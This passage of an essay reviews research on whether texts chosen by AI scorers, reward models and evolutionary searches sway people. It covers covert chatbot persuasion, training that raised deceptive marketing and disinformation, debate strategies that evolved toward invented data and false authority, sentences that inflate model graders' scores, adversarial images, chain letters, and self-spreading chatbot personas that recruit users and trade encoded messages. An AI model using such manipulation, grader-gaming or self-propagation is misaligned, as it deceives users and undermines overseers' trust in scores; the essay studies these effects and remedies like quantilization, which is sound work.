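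Getting people to pay attention is a larger problem. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that laboratory persuasion has not carried over to politics. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to send text messages got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations gained traction with real audiences.

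The response rates are stronger evidence than the election results. AI advertisements could have moved voters by a point while other forces moved them several points the other way, and nobody can observe the same election without the advertisements. Tadepalli also limits the argument to direct political communication, excluding cases such as an AI controlling a platform's recommendations. Headline tests are closer to the excluded cases. Their scores come from people who are already browsing, so selection by clicks does work in ordinary life, at least for increasing clicks.

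Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, guesses that AI is somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion, broadly defined. This guess is based more on the apparent lack of real-world effects than on the experiments, which Linch considers contrived. The donation test, for example, involved only fractions of a pound.

A field experiment with a comparison group supports these doubts. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them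 had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation with the same models moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The small effect of covert persuasion was therefore not due to weak models.

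Low exposure was one obstacle. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the weak result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among participants who did encounter the argument. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

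The experiment tested one political issue and one method, an instruction to the chatbot. Selection by approval could behave differently because it does not depend on a chance to raise a particular issue. If a scorer favours replies that validate the user, it can do so in conversations about work, health or family as well as politics. The resulting small effects would reach far more conversations, but they would push users in different directions instead of towards one policy.

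Participants who had the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations, although they used it just as much during the experiment. A company that selected replies by whether users recommended its service might therefore select against covert persuasion.

A reward model may also score covert persuasion above open persuasion. Velez and colleagues generated new replies to the opening messages of 437 covert conversations, using the openly persuasive instruction, and scored the original and new replies with a public reward model. The original, covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. A service that chose replies with this model would tend to avoid open attempts to persuade. The comparison did not include replies from an ordinary chatbot, so the reward model might score replies without persuasion higher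 still.

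## Whether outputs chosen by a model also sway people

When a reward model gives covert persuasion a high score, it may have learned a preference that people share, or it may be responding to features that no person would notice. The same uncertainty applies to any search in which a model does the scoring, because the search selects whatever raises the score. The selected text will sway readers if it scored well because of a weakness the model shares with people, but not if it scored well because of a quirk specific to the model.

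An experiment can separate these cases by comparing winners with unselected outputs from the same generator in three ways:

| Scoring model's rating | Unrelated model's rating | New people's reactions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same | Same | A private quirk of the scorer |
| Higher | Higher | Same | A weakness that models share |
| Higher | Higher | Stronger | A weakness shared with people, or real merit |

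To tell whether selected outputs persuade people by exploiting a weakness or through their merit, researchers need cases with a known right answer. If selection makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, merit is a poor explanation for the outputs' influence.

The size of the effect on people also matters. Under the normal-distribution assumption used earlier, the best of 16 drafts scores 1.77 standard deviations above average. If that draft raises donations by 0.35 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gain in score has carried over to donations.

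### Training on the choices of simulated shoppers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated audiences to train two small open models, a Qwen model and a Llama model. Each model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two speeches for a political candidate or two social media posts about a news article, and was told to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members with short biographies, each of whom picked one of the two texts. The researchers trained the model on the texts that most of the audience picked. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

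This is best-of-n sampling with n equal to 2, followed by training on the winners. To measure the result, El and Zou compared texts from the trained and original models on new products, candidates and articles. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for harmful content. The paper's headline results are these:

| Task | Gain with the simulated audience | Relative rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
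| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation, 22.3% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, 188.6% |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% gain in sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons. Harmful content increased from low starting rates. Deceptive pitches went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in a set of 1,024. Social media posts with disinformation increased more, from about 17 to 49. "Disinformation" here means any figure that wasn't in the source, such as a death toll of 80 when the article gave the figure as at least 78.

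Only the social media pair comes from a single trained model. The version of Llama that raised sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and the 14.0% increase came from the version trained with text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, deceptive marketing and populist language still rose on average, but disinformation in speeches did not. Selection by a simulated audience therefore made some kinds of harmful content more common, but which kinds depended on the model and the audience.

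El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, with one pitch written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The same model had won 55.9% of comparisons with simulated customers, so the gain was as large with people. The evidence is somewhat weaker than 925 choices suggest, because the statistical test treated them as independent although they came from the same 38 people and 49 pairs. The study also measured only which pitch participants said would make them more likely to buy, not whether they bought anything.

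False claims probably explain little of this preference, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been deceptive. The speeches and posts had no human audience, so the study cannot show whether people would favour the added disinformation. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims.

### Debates judged by models and by people

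Selecting for persuasion can also help a judge find the truth if someone argues the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. In a debate, two models that had read the story defended rival answers. For comparison, a single "consultant" model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers generated 16 candidates for each argument and used GPT-4 Turbo to pick the one most likely to persuade the judge.

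| Judges | Accuracy without help | With a lone consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues varied the amount of selection only in tests with model judges. With more selection, consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, so the judge's accuracy fell. In debates, more persuasive models gained more when they defended the right answer, and accuracy rose. A persuader with no opponent to point out the flaws in its argument can therefore exploit a judge's weaknesses, at least when the judge is a model.

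The human results cannot show how much selection added, because every debater and consultant used best-of-16 sampling. People were 18 percentage points more accurate with a lone consultant than without help, so the model-selected arguments helped them on average. But they did badly when the consultant was defending the wrong answer, and often failed to elicit the quotations that would have exposed it. Software also marked which quotations really appeared in the story, which limited how much the debaters and consultants could make up.

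Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, applied evolutionary search to the same kind of debate. They started with 35 instructions on how to argue, divided into seven families such as logic, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters following these instructions competed before a model judge. The software then removed the worst half of each family, and a language model wrote variants of the rest. One version of the search rewarded instructions that won debates, regardless of which answer was correct, while the other rewarded pairs of instructions that together led the judge to the correct answer.

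Strategies selected for winning generalised better than those selected for truth in 10 of 12 comparisons. The gap between the judge's accuracy on the training questions and on new ones was smaller by up to 13.94 percentage points. The largest difference came from the smallest model, trained on three questions. With 100 questions, the difference was at most about three points, and one of the three models did better when selected for truth.

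These results do not contradict El and Zou's. This study tested whether debaters generalised to new questions, but kept the same judge, which came from the same model family as the debaters. No people took part. A debater who invents a fact also faces an opponent who has read the story, whereas nobody answers a false sales pitch.

Deception did well even with an opponent. In one run, the deception family overtook logic in the last two generations and reached the highest average rating. In a published example, its instructions began as short commands such as "You invent data" and became long directions to pose as a leading authority and claim that experts broadly agree. Whether this would work on people depends on whether they respond to claims of authority as models do.

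### What moves models and what moves people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared eight models with users of r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted replies chosen by a model. The comparison used an older collection of 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's view and the other had not. The models played the poster and judged whether each reply would change their view.

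They were right about 54–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did best. If the judge in the Zurich tournament had picked the more convincing of two replies 59% of the time, the most convincing of the 16 replies would have won about 12% of tournaments, compared with 6% by chance.

Some of this disagreement may arise because people differ in what convinces them. The study did not test whether other people could predict what each poster would find convincing, and they might have done little better than the models. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so a second model's approval is weak evidence that a text will persuade people.

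Chen and colleagues also estimated how features of a reply were associated with the odds of a changed view. In this table, a figure above 1 means higher odds, and a figure below 1 means lower odds. The features have different units, so the useful comparison is between people and models within a row.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| A link to another page | 1.16 | 1.11 |
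| Little vocabulary shared with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Confident wording | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |

A search scored by these models would favour long replies with links, which people also found more convincing, but it would tend to reject replies that brought in new material, even though people found those more convincing too. The difference over confident wording is less certain, because 1.07 and 1.01 are close, although only 1.07 differs clearly from 1. All of these are associations, so a reply with links may succeed because its writer took more trouble. If so, adding links to a poor reply would achieve little.

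Models and people also responded differently to appeals to emotion and credibility. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded people 42% of the time but models only 24% of the time, though this comparison is rough because there were only about 60 such replies. Replies that combined emotion with credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, persuaded people 43% of the time and models 49% of the time. If this pattern holds more widely, the false authority that evolved in the debates may work better on models than on people.

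Rewording the scorer's instructions could also make the texts it chooses more or less persuasive to people. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer arguments, and most of the features' effects moved closer to those for people. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so a uniform drop in acceptance would not change which text it selects, but the shift in the features' effects could.

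In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a model give a higher score by adding persuasive sentences to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They tried seven techniques on 14 model judges, which scored each solution from 0 to 5. The mathematics stayed the same, so any rise in the score came from the added sentence.

Scores rose by up to 8%. For four of the judges, Hwang and colleagues counted how often each technique raised scores across six sets of problems, giving 24 combinations of judge and problem set. The strongest technique was to say that the solution was consistent with the judge's past assessments. It raised scores in 22 combinations, by an average of 3.55% across those 22. Appeals to pity raised scores in only seven. Saying that most people agreed with the solution lowered the scores GPT-4o gave on all six sets.

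A 3.55% rise is only about a tenth of a point, but it can decide a close comparison. When one judge compared pairs of solutions, adding the appeal to consistency raised the win rate from 36% to 42%. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to increase the score inflation, because the persuasive language then appeared in its reasoning.

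Hwang and colleagues did not test these sentences on people, and some are unlikely to persuade a human reader. One describes the judge as a model designed to value logic and accuracy, and so naturally aligned with the solution's reasoning. That sentence would puzzle a supporter reading a charity appeal. Flattery and claims of expert approval are more likely to work on people, since people have long used them on one another.

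Pity and purely emotional appeals were weak, which suggests that a general-purpose model judge could undervalue the charity's hint of blame. A reward model trained on people's choices might not, because those choices would reflect their reactions to emotional language.

### Pictures built to fool vision networks

Images provide a second test of transfer, and the right answer is less open to dispute. An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image-recognition network mislabels it. The usual method uses the network's internal calculations to find which small changes most raise the probability of the wrong label. This search is much more efficient than best-of-n sampling, though it has no access to the internal workings of the human viewer.

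In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, each with an added blurring step that imitates the eye. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by high-contrast patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, they flipped each alteration upside down before adding it, which degrades the picture about as much but means the alteration no longer lines up with what the picture shows.

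People made more mistakes with the adversarial pictures than with the controls. When neither label was correct, they were also more likely than chance to choose the one that the alteration favoured. With no time limit, the alterations generally did not change what people saw.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, in which errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points. The influence carried over to other networks far more strongly than to people. Elsayed and colleagues' alterations succeeded 57–89% of the time against two networks not used in the search.

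Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller alterations, which changed each colour value by at most 2 to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat, which they could do without mistaking the object for a cat. Across three experiments with nearly 1,200 people, they picked the version the networks scored higher about 53–57% of the time. The influence was real but slight, and it showed up because the two versions gave people almost no other basis for choosing.

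Other researchers have questioned how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between them was weak, varied greatly from person to person and image to image, and fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and labels. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably anticipate the labels that machines would give, but this doesn't show that people would make the same mistakes themselves.

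The effect on people can be much larger if a different network guides the search. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary networks with "robustified" ones, which had been trained on adversarial images so that small alterations no longer caused them to misclassify. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations from an ordinary network barely affected their answers, but alterations of the same overall size from a robustified network led them to name a different animal about 90% of the time. When the search aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

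It is debatable whether these viewers were fooled. *L-WISE* (2024) used similar alterations to help people learn to classify pictures, strengthening the correct category in each one. The paper raises the question of whether the alterations bring out features already in the picture or add new ones. In one case the semblance of an extra antelope appeared in the foreground, so a viewer who reports an antelope in that picture is describing something visible.

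Making a network harder to fool removes many of the quirks it doesn't share with people, so the changes that still affect it are more likely to affect people too. Using several networks may have the same effect. In an informal test on one picture of a cat, Elsayed and colleagues found that the altered picture looked more like a dog as the number of networks it had to fool increased. If text behaves similarly, a charity that replaced one reward model with several would select fewer meaningless texts and more that move its supporters, whether by good reasons or by guilt.

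### Which kinds of influence carry over

High-scoring texts seem most likely to sway people when the scorer has learned from people's reactions to similar texts. The reward model in the UK persuasion studies had learned from measured changes of opinion, and the replies it chose from the open models were more persuasive to new listeners. In a small study of electronics listings, simulated shoppers had no such training for the task, yet their preferences closely matched those of real people. But writing a sales pitch is a familiar task, and one small study is not enough to expect the same match for political speeches or personal advice.

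Influence that works only because the scorer is a judge or a model should not carry over to people reading the text. This includes appeals to past assessments and alterations that exploit one ordinary network. A search can select largely for such features, which is one reason to expect a smaller effect on readers than on the score. Readers also have some protection because the search does not favor texts that would move people without raising the score, which may include purely emotional appeals.

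False statements can mislead readers whether or not they help to persuade anyone. In El and Zou's study, a pitch for a watch case described it as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The phrase may have persuaded the simulated shoppers, or it may only have accompanied livelier writing that did. Either way, a real shopper who reads it will probably believe the case is silicone.

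## Texts that get their readers to spread them

Some texts get their readers to copy them and pass them on, whereas a sales pitch usually has no further effect once the shopper has decided whether to buy. When people copy some versions of a text more than others, they unknowingly carry out an evolutionary search. Each version's score is the number of copies people make of it, which nobody has to calculate.

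Selection among texts requires only that copies differ, that each copy resembles the text it came from, and that some versions lead to more copies than others. Suppose 1,000 copies of a letter are in circulation, and 100 of them set a deadline for passing it on. If a letter with a deadline leads to 1.5 new letters on average and a letter without one leads to 1, the next generation has 150 letters with a deadline and 900 without. The share with a deadline has risen from 10% to 14.3%, even though nobody compared the two versions.

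The general rule resembles the covariance formula for best-of-n sampling. Let c be the number of new copies that a text leads to, and g any property of the text. If copying is exact,

change in average g = Cov(g, c) / E[c]

A text's share of the next generation is c/E[c] times its current share. The new average of g is therefore E[g × c]/E[c], and subtracting the current average, E[g], gives the formula, which biologists call the Price equation. In the example, the covariance is 0.045 and the average number of copies is 1.05, so the share rises by 4.3 percentage points.

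The formula describes each version's share of the letters, and a version can gain share while the whole chain dies out. The chain keeps going only if each letter leads to at least one more on average. If a letter asks for 20 copies, at least 1 in 20 recipients must comply.

### Chain letters

Chain letters are the best-documented case. *The 'St Jude' mind virus* (Goodenough and Dawkins, *Nature*, 1994) is about a letter that Goodenough received in Vermont in March of that year. In its stories about earlier recipients, one man forgot the letter and lost his job, then found a better one after sending out 20 copies. Another threw the letter away and died nine days later. A woman in California put off retyping a faded copy and had expensive car trouble, but got a new car after she typed it. From her story, readers also learn what to do when a photocopy becomes hard to read.

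The mathematician Daniel VanArsdale has built an archive of more than 900 dated chain letters. In *Chain Letter Evolution* (1998), he reports that copy quotas and deadlines appeared in English-language letters around 1905. Later letters included two stories, one exploiting any good luck that recipients noticed and the other any bad luck, so whatever happened to recipients after the letter arrived could seem to confirm it.

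Some changes to chain letters spread even though they probably began as mistakes. In one case, a letter that had asked for 5 copies within 24 hours came to ask for 24 copies. If everyone who complies sends the full number, this reduces the share of recipients who must comply to keep the letter circulating from 20% to about 4%.

In early charity chain letters, selection worked against the authors' wishes. Each sender had to add one to a number at the top, and the chain was supposed to end when the number reached a stated maximum. Letters that kept the original maximum stopped, so VanArsdale found that a few years after a launch, usually only letters with an inflated maximum were still circulating. An appeal for used stamps to fund a children's ward in Australia was numbered 173 out of 180 in 1900, and a copy from ten years later was numbered 375 out of 480.

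The most dramatic change began in 1979, when someone added a postscript ending in "It Works" to one letter. Within a few years, copies descended from that letter had replaced millions of similar letters without the postscript. The postscript need not have given the letter a large advantage. VanArsdale estimates that the letters went through more than 4,000 generations of copying in roughly a century, or about 40 a year. At that rate, a version that starts as one letter in a million can make up half of all letters in three years if it leads to 12% more copies per generation than its rivals.

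Email reduced the variation because people usually forward messages unchanged. VanArsdale notes that an offhand change or copying error therefore rarely causes a chain email to surge in circulation. New versions mostly come from deliberate hoaxes and calculated revisions.

### Selection or authorship

Someone wrote every chain letter, so a feature that helps a letter spread may be the writer's design rather than a result of selection. The first step in telling the two apart is to work out which letters descend from which others.

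Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, reconstructed a family tree for 33 letters collected between 1980 and 1995. They think recipients photocopied each letter until it was barely legible, and then someone retyped it and introduced errors. To measure how closely two letters were related, they used a program that shrinks files by removing repetition:

relatedness = (size of A + size of B − size of both together) / size of both together

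If two letters compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,250 bytes together, their relatedness is 60%. Unrelated letters score 0% and identical ones 100%.

Letters that shared a change nearly always ended up on the same branch. For example, the name of St Jude and a sum of $470,000 appeared on only one branch. Arbitrary details like these are good evidence of common descent, because two people are unlikely to invent the same ones. One letter had features from two branches, so its writer had probably combined two versions.

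The parts a letter needed to circulate did not change. The misfortunes in the stories varied more, and unfamiliar names varied most. Selection would produce this pattern, since a letter that lost its copying instructions would no longer be copied. Typists would also contribute, because they notice mistakes that spoil the sense and overlook a misspelled name. In one line of letters, a general who "lost his life" became a man who "lost his wife". Someone also changed "his death" to "her death", probably just so the sentence would make sense.

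VanArsdale's dated archive is stronger evidence for selection. It shows that the descendants of a single letter with some new feature repeatedly replaced all similar letters. One replacement could be luck, for instance if an early recipient had unusually many friends to write to, but repeated replacements are harder to explain that way. A direct test would have been to mail otherwise identical letters with and without the postscript and count the copies of each.

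VanArsdale judges that most of the successful changes began as deliberate innovations, although the people who made them often did not foresee why they would succeed. People supplied the variations, as a language model does in many evolutionary searches, and other people's copying determined which ones lasted.

### Chatbot personas

In 2025, chatbot users began spreading texts that seemed to work in a similar way. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes personas (characters that a chatbot adopts in conversation) that users believed had "awakened". The personas encouraged users to help more personas like them appear. Lopez named them Spiral Personas because so many wrote about spirals.

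Their users posted several kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. "Spores" are records that let people restore a particular persona elsewhere. Users also posted long manifestos, many openly intended to enter the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the intended kind of persona.

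Lopez found the cases by looking through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mainly on Reddit. There were almost no cases before January 2025, and they multiplied at the start of April. The vast majority started with GPT-4o. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* gives the same starting date and describes users publishing seeds they had found online, so people were at least copying the prompts. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, users moved personas from GPT-4o to several other companies' models, and about 30% of the personas that CivAI tracked later organised some kind of project.

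Searches of public posts miss anyone who had a similar conversation but didn't post about it, so they cannot show how often these personas recruit their users. TechRepublic reports an uncertain estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so even if every case had involved ChatGPT, that would be about 1 in 19,000 of its daily users. With so many conversations, even a very rare reaction can produce enough posts to fill several online forums.

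Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the private chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. Participants devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. Later versions of the text descended from earlier ones, but it was for that person's private use. The study did not measure whether such texts spread to other people, and its participants are not typical users.

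### Why the personas spread

Users may post these texts because they believe them. A commenter on Lopez's essay argued that people who think a sentient being is in trouble will naturally try to help it, and that parasitism is a poor description of misguided altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as an infectious text without mentioning what Christians believe. Another commenter replied that the versions that spread best will claim sentience whether or not the claim is true.

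These views are compatible. People can copy a text because they believe it, just as they copied chain letters because they feared bad luck. But the first commenter is right that calling a text a replicator explains little until someone says which of its features make people copy it. Lopez thinks altruism and curiosity matter, along with a sense of self-importance that the chatbots encourage. Other commenters suspected that many users already had this sense and the chatbots only reinforced it.

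Training is another likely cause. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, report that AI companies' policy choices influence such behaviour, and that one model service behaved in the opposite way when they tested it again two months later. The timing also fits, since Lopez mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, and the phenomenon subsided noticeably in August, when OpenAI briefly retired the model.

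The personas may also be a kind of role-play that models can already do before anyone sends them a seed. One commenter had been recording similar themes in language models for years, and others traced some of the imagery to internet fiction. Another compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits hardly any information because the other protein could already misfold, and a seed might likewise only trigger something the model can already do.

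Lopez's evidence partly supports this. Users were upset to find that other people had "their" ideas, which suggests that the personas' shared themes often arose independently rather than through copying. A 50% success rate is also uninformative unless we know how often a freshly written mystical prompt works. However, a commenter who had gone through such an episode reported that one short text recreated the same persona in several companies' models, although reasoning models drifted away from it. Shared arbitrary details revealed the chain letters' ancestry, so a better test would use seeds with different details of this kind, such as invented names, and check whether they reappear in the personas and in the new seeds they write.

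The most alarming possibility is that a goal-directed model recruits people deliberately. Lopez takes this seriously because people with very different interests posted about the same subjects, and because some personas exchanged encoded messages that their users probably could not read. But the shared subjects show only that the model supplied much of the content. A model with the goal of spreading itself should change its methods when they stop working, and Lopez's cases were not set up to test that. Lopez thinks unplanned parasitism is the most likely explanation and that the personas are mostly not malicious.

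The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona might sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively, so the persona's apparent intentions reveal little about why the pattern spreads. The essay predicts that by late 2026, distinct strains should have appeared for different routes, such as public posts and private relationships. Features that help with copying should have lasted, while spirals and alchemical symbols should have drifted. If everything still looked alike, that would be evidence against strong selection. Checking these predictions would take a dated archive of seeds, similar to VanArsdale's archive of letters.

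### An experiment with AI readers

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary search that scored texts by how well they spread among AI agents. A language model wrote texts meant to spread a belief, such as concern for whales, and revised the ones that spread best. In one set-up, an agent carrying the text exchanged messages with a fresh agent. The researchers then wiped the fresh agent's conversation but left its files. If the agent had saved the text and instructions to spread it, it went on to exchange messages with another agent. Some chains ran for ten steps.

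Agents often rephrased the message, and in some chains the original belief faded while the text kept spreading just as well. When the researchers also scored texts on whether the belief survived, the search found texts that included instructions to copy them exactly. The copying instructions in chain letters had stayed intact in much the same way.

The successful texts contained many of the themes Lopez had found. To test whether selection had produced these themes, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared texts that had evolved to spread well with new texts that the same language model wrote from the same instructions.

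| Theme | New texts | Evolved texts |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 86% | 79% |
| Resonance, echoes or mirrors | 29% | 22% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 14% |

Most themes were about as common before selection as after, so they came mainly from the generator. Removing them made the texts spread less well on average, especially those with harmful content, but some texts spread well without them. These results support the idea that models already associate such imagery with spreading a message, but do not show why people pass such messages on.

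A short warning in an agent's instructions also prevented nearly all of the spread, and the search failed on a simulated social network, where other posts diluted the message. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread texts, but none was very successful. The language model that revised the texts had been told they were supposed to spread, so it did not vary them blindly.

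### When copying is not scored

The charity's reward model doesn't score drafts on whether readers would spread them, but its software could still select one that readers would spread. As with any other property, selection makes this more likely only if such drafts are over-represented among the top scorers. Suppose 5% of drafts would get supporters to forward the email, and these all score in the top 10%, spread evenly across that range. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts would then be one of them 41% of the time.

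A score based on engagement might provide this link. In the chat logs, conversations lasted more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, and Lopez's users campaigned for chatbots they believed to be sentient. A company that selected replies by conversation length might therefore favour claims of sentience that also lead to recruitment. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* similarly predicted that a model trained to maximise engagement or upvotes would learn to produce vaguely spiritual text for receptive users.

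Both halves of this argument rest on correlations. People fascinated by machine consciousness may both elicit claims of sentience and talk for longer. Even if such claims increase both conversation length and copying, the longest conversations may not lead to the most copies, since a user absorbed in a private relationship may never post anything. Some scorers may also penalise recruitment. VanArsdale notes that chain emails drew criticism and ridicule when people posted them to mailing lists, and a rater might mark down a text that includes a plea for copies.

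The GPT-4o update that rewarded users' thumbs-up ratings cannot have caused the jump in cases that Lopez dates to the start of April 2025, because OpenAI released it late that month. The update would otherwise seem a natural test, because it scored approval but not copying.

A single search can select a text that gets readers to spread it by accident, but such texts can keep improving only if their copies return to the search. Copies can return as parents in an evolutionary search, as prompts that users paste into a chatbot, or as training data. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an example involving training data. Academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers, and language models later presented it to users as a real disorder. A persona may be able to return in the same way. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*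 (2026) collected 4,536 stories from 12 models to study how Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, passes between models through text about it.

Once copies of a text return to the pool the search draws from, copying affects the result even if it doesn't affect the score. A text with twice as many copies has twice as many chances of being drawn, so the search is more likely to select texts that both score well and have many copies.

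No experiment appears to have shown that a fixed scorer selects texts that people spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues scored texts directly on how much they spread and used AI readers, while the chat logs don't measure copying between people. A suitable experiment would show new readers either the highest-scoring of n texts or a random one from the same generator, let them forward it, and count how many did. It would then have to track whether the next readers also forwarded the text, because a text that one person shares may spread no further.

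## Ways of searching that select less for influence

If a scorer favours texts that influence their readers, the people running the search can still choose such texts less often by selecting less strongly, changing what earns a high score, or testing the winners on new readers before release. Each remedy has a drawback, usually the loss of some of the quality they hoped to gain from selection.

### Accepting a good enough draft

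The simplest change is to stop at the first acceptable candidate, as described earlier for avoiding a ranking of siren worlds. The charity sets a minimum score, generates one draft at a time and sends the first that reaches the minimum. If 5% of drafts reach it, this takes 20 drafts on average. Alternatively, the charity can generate a large batch and choose at random among the acceptable drafts. Any given text has the same chance of being sent under either rule, and scoring above the minimum doesn't increase that chance, so a guilt trip with an exceptionally high score has no advantage over a plain appeal that just passes.

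Accepting the first draft that reaches a minimum score helps more when the minimum is easier to reach. If only one draft in a million reaches it, finding an acceptable draft takes a search through about a million, and a manipulative text that passes is a million times as likely to be chosen as it would be without selection.

A quantilizer avoids this problem by fixing the share of candidates that qualify instead of the score they need. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A q-quantilizer ranks the generator's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Every text in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all others become impossible. As long as harm is never negative, it follows that

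expected harm after selection ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary output

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limits as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. These limits apply to every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, no matter how bad the scorer is.

With q = 0.05, the charity could generate 100 drafts and send one of the top five at random. If the model writes a certain kind of text once in a billion drafts, the charity would send it at most once in 50 million searches. If 1% of drafts are manipulative and they fill the top 1% of scores, 20% of the drafts sent would be manipulative, compared with 63% if the charity always sent the best of 100. But if 5% of drafts are manipulative, every draft sent could be manipulative.

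Best-of-20 also makes no output more than 20 times as likely, by the n-fold bound, but its average score is lower. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 drafts averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, while a random draft from the top 5% (quantilizing with q = 0.05) averages 2.06. The essay *When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that quantilizing gives the highest expected score of any rule that makes no output more than 1/q times as likely.

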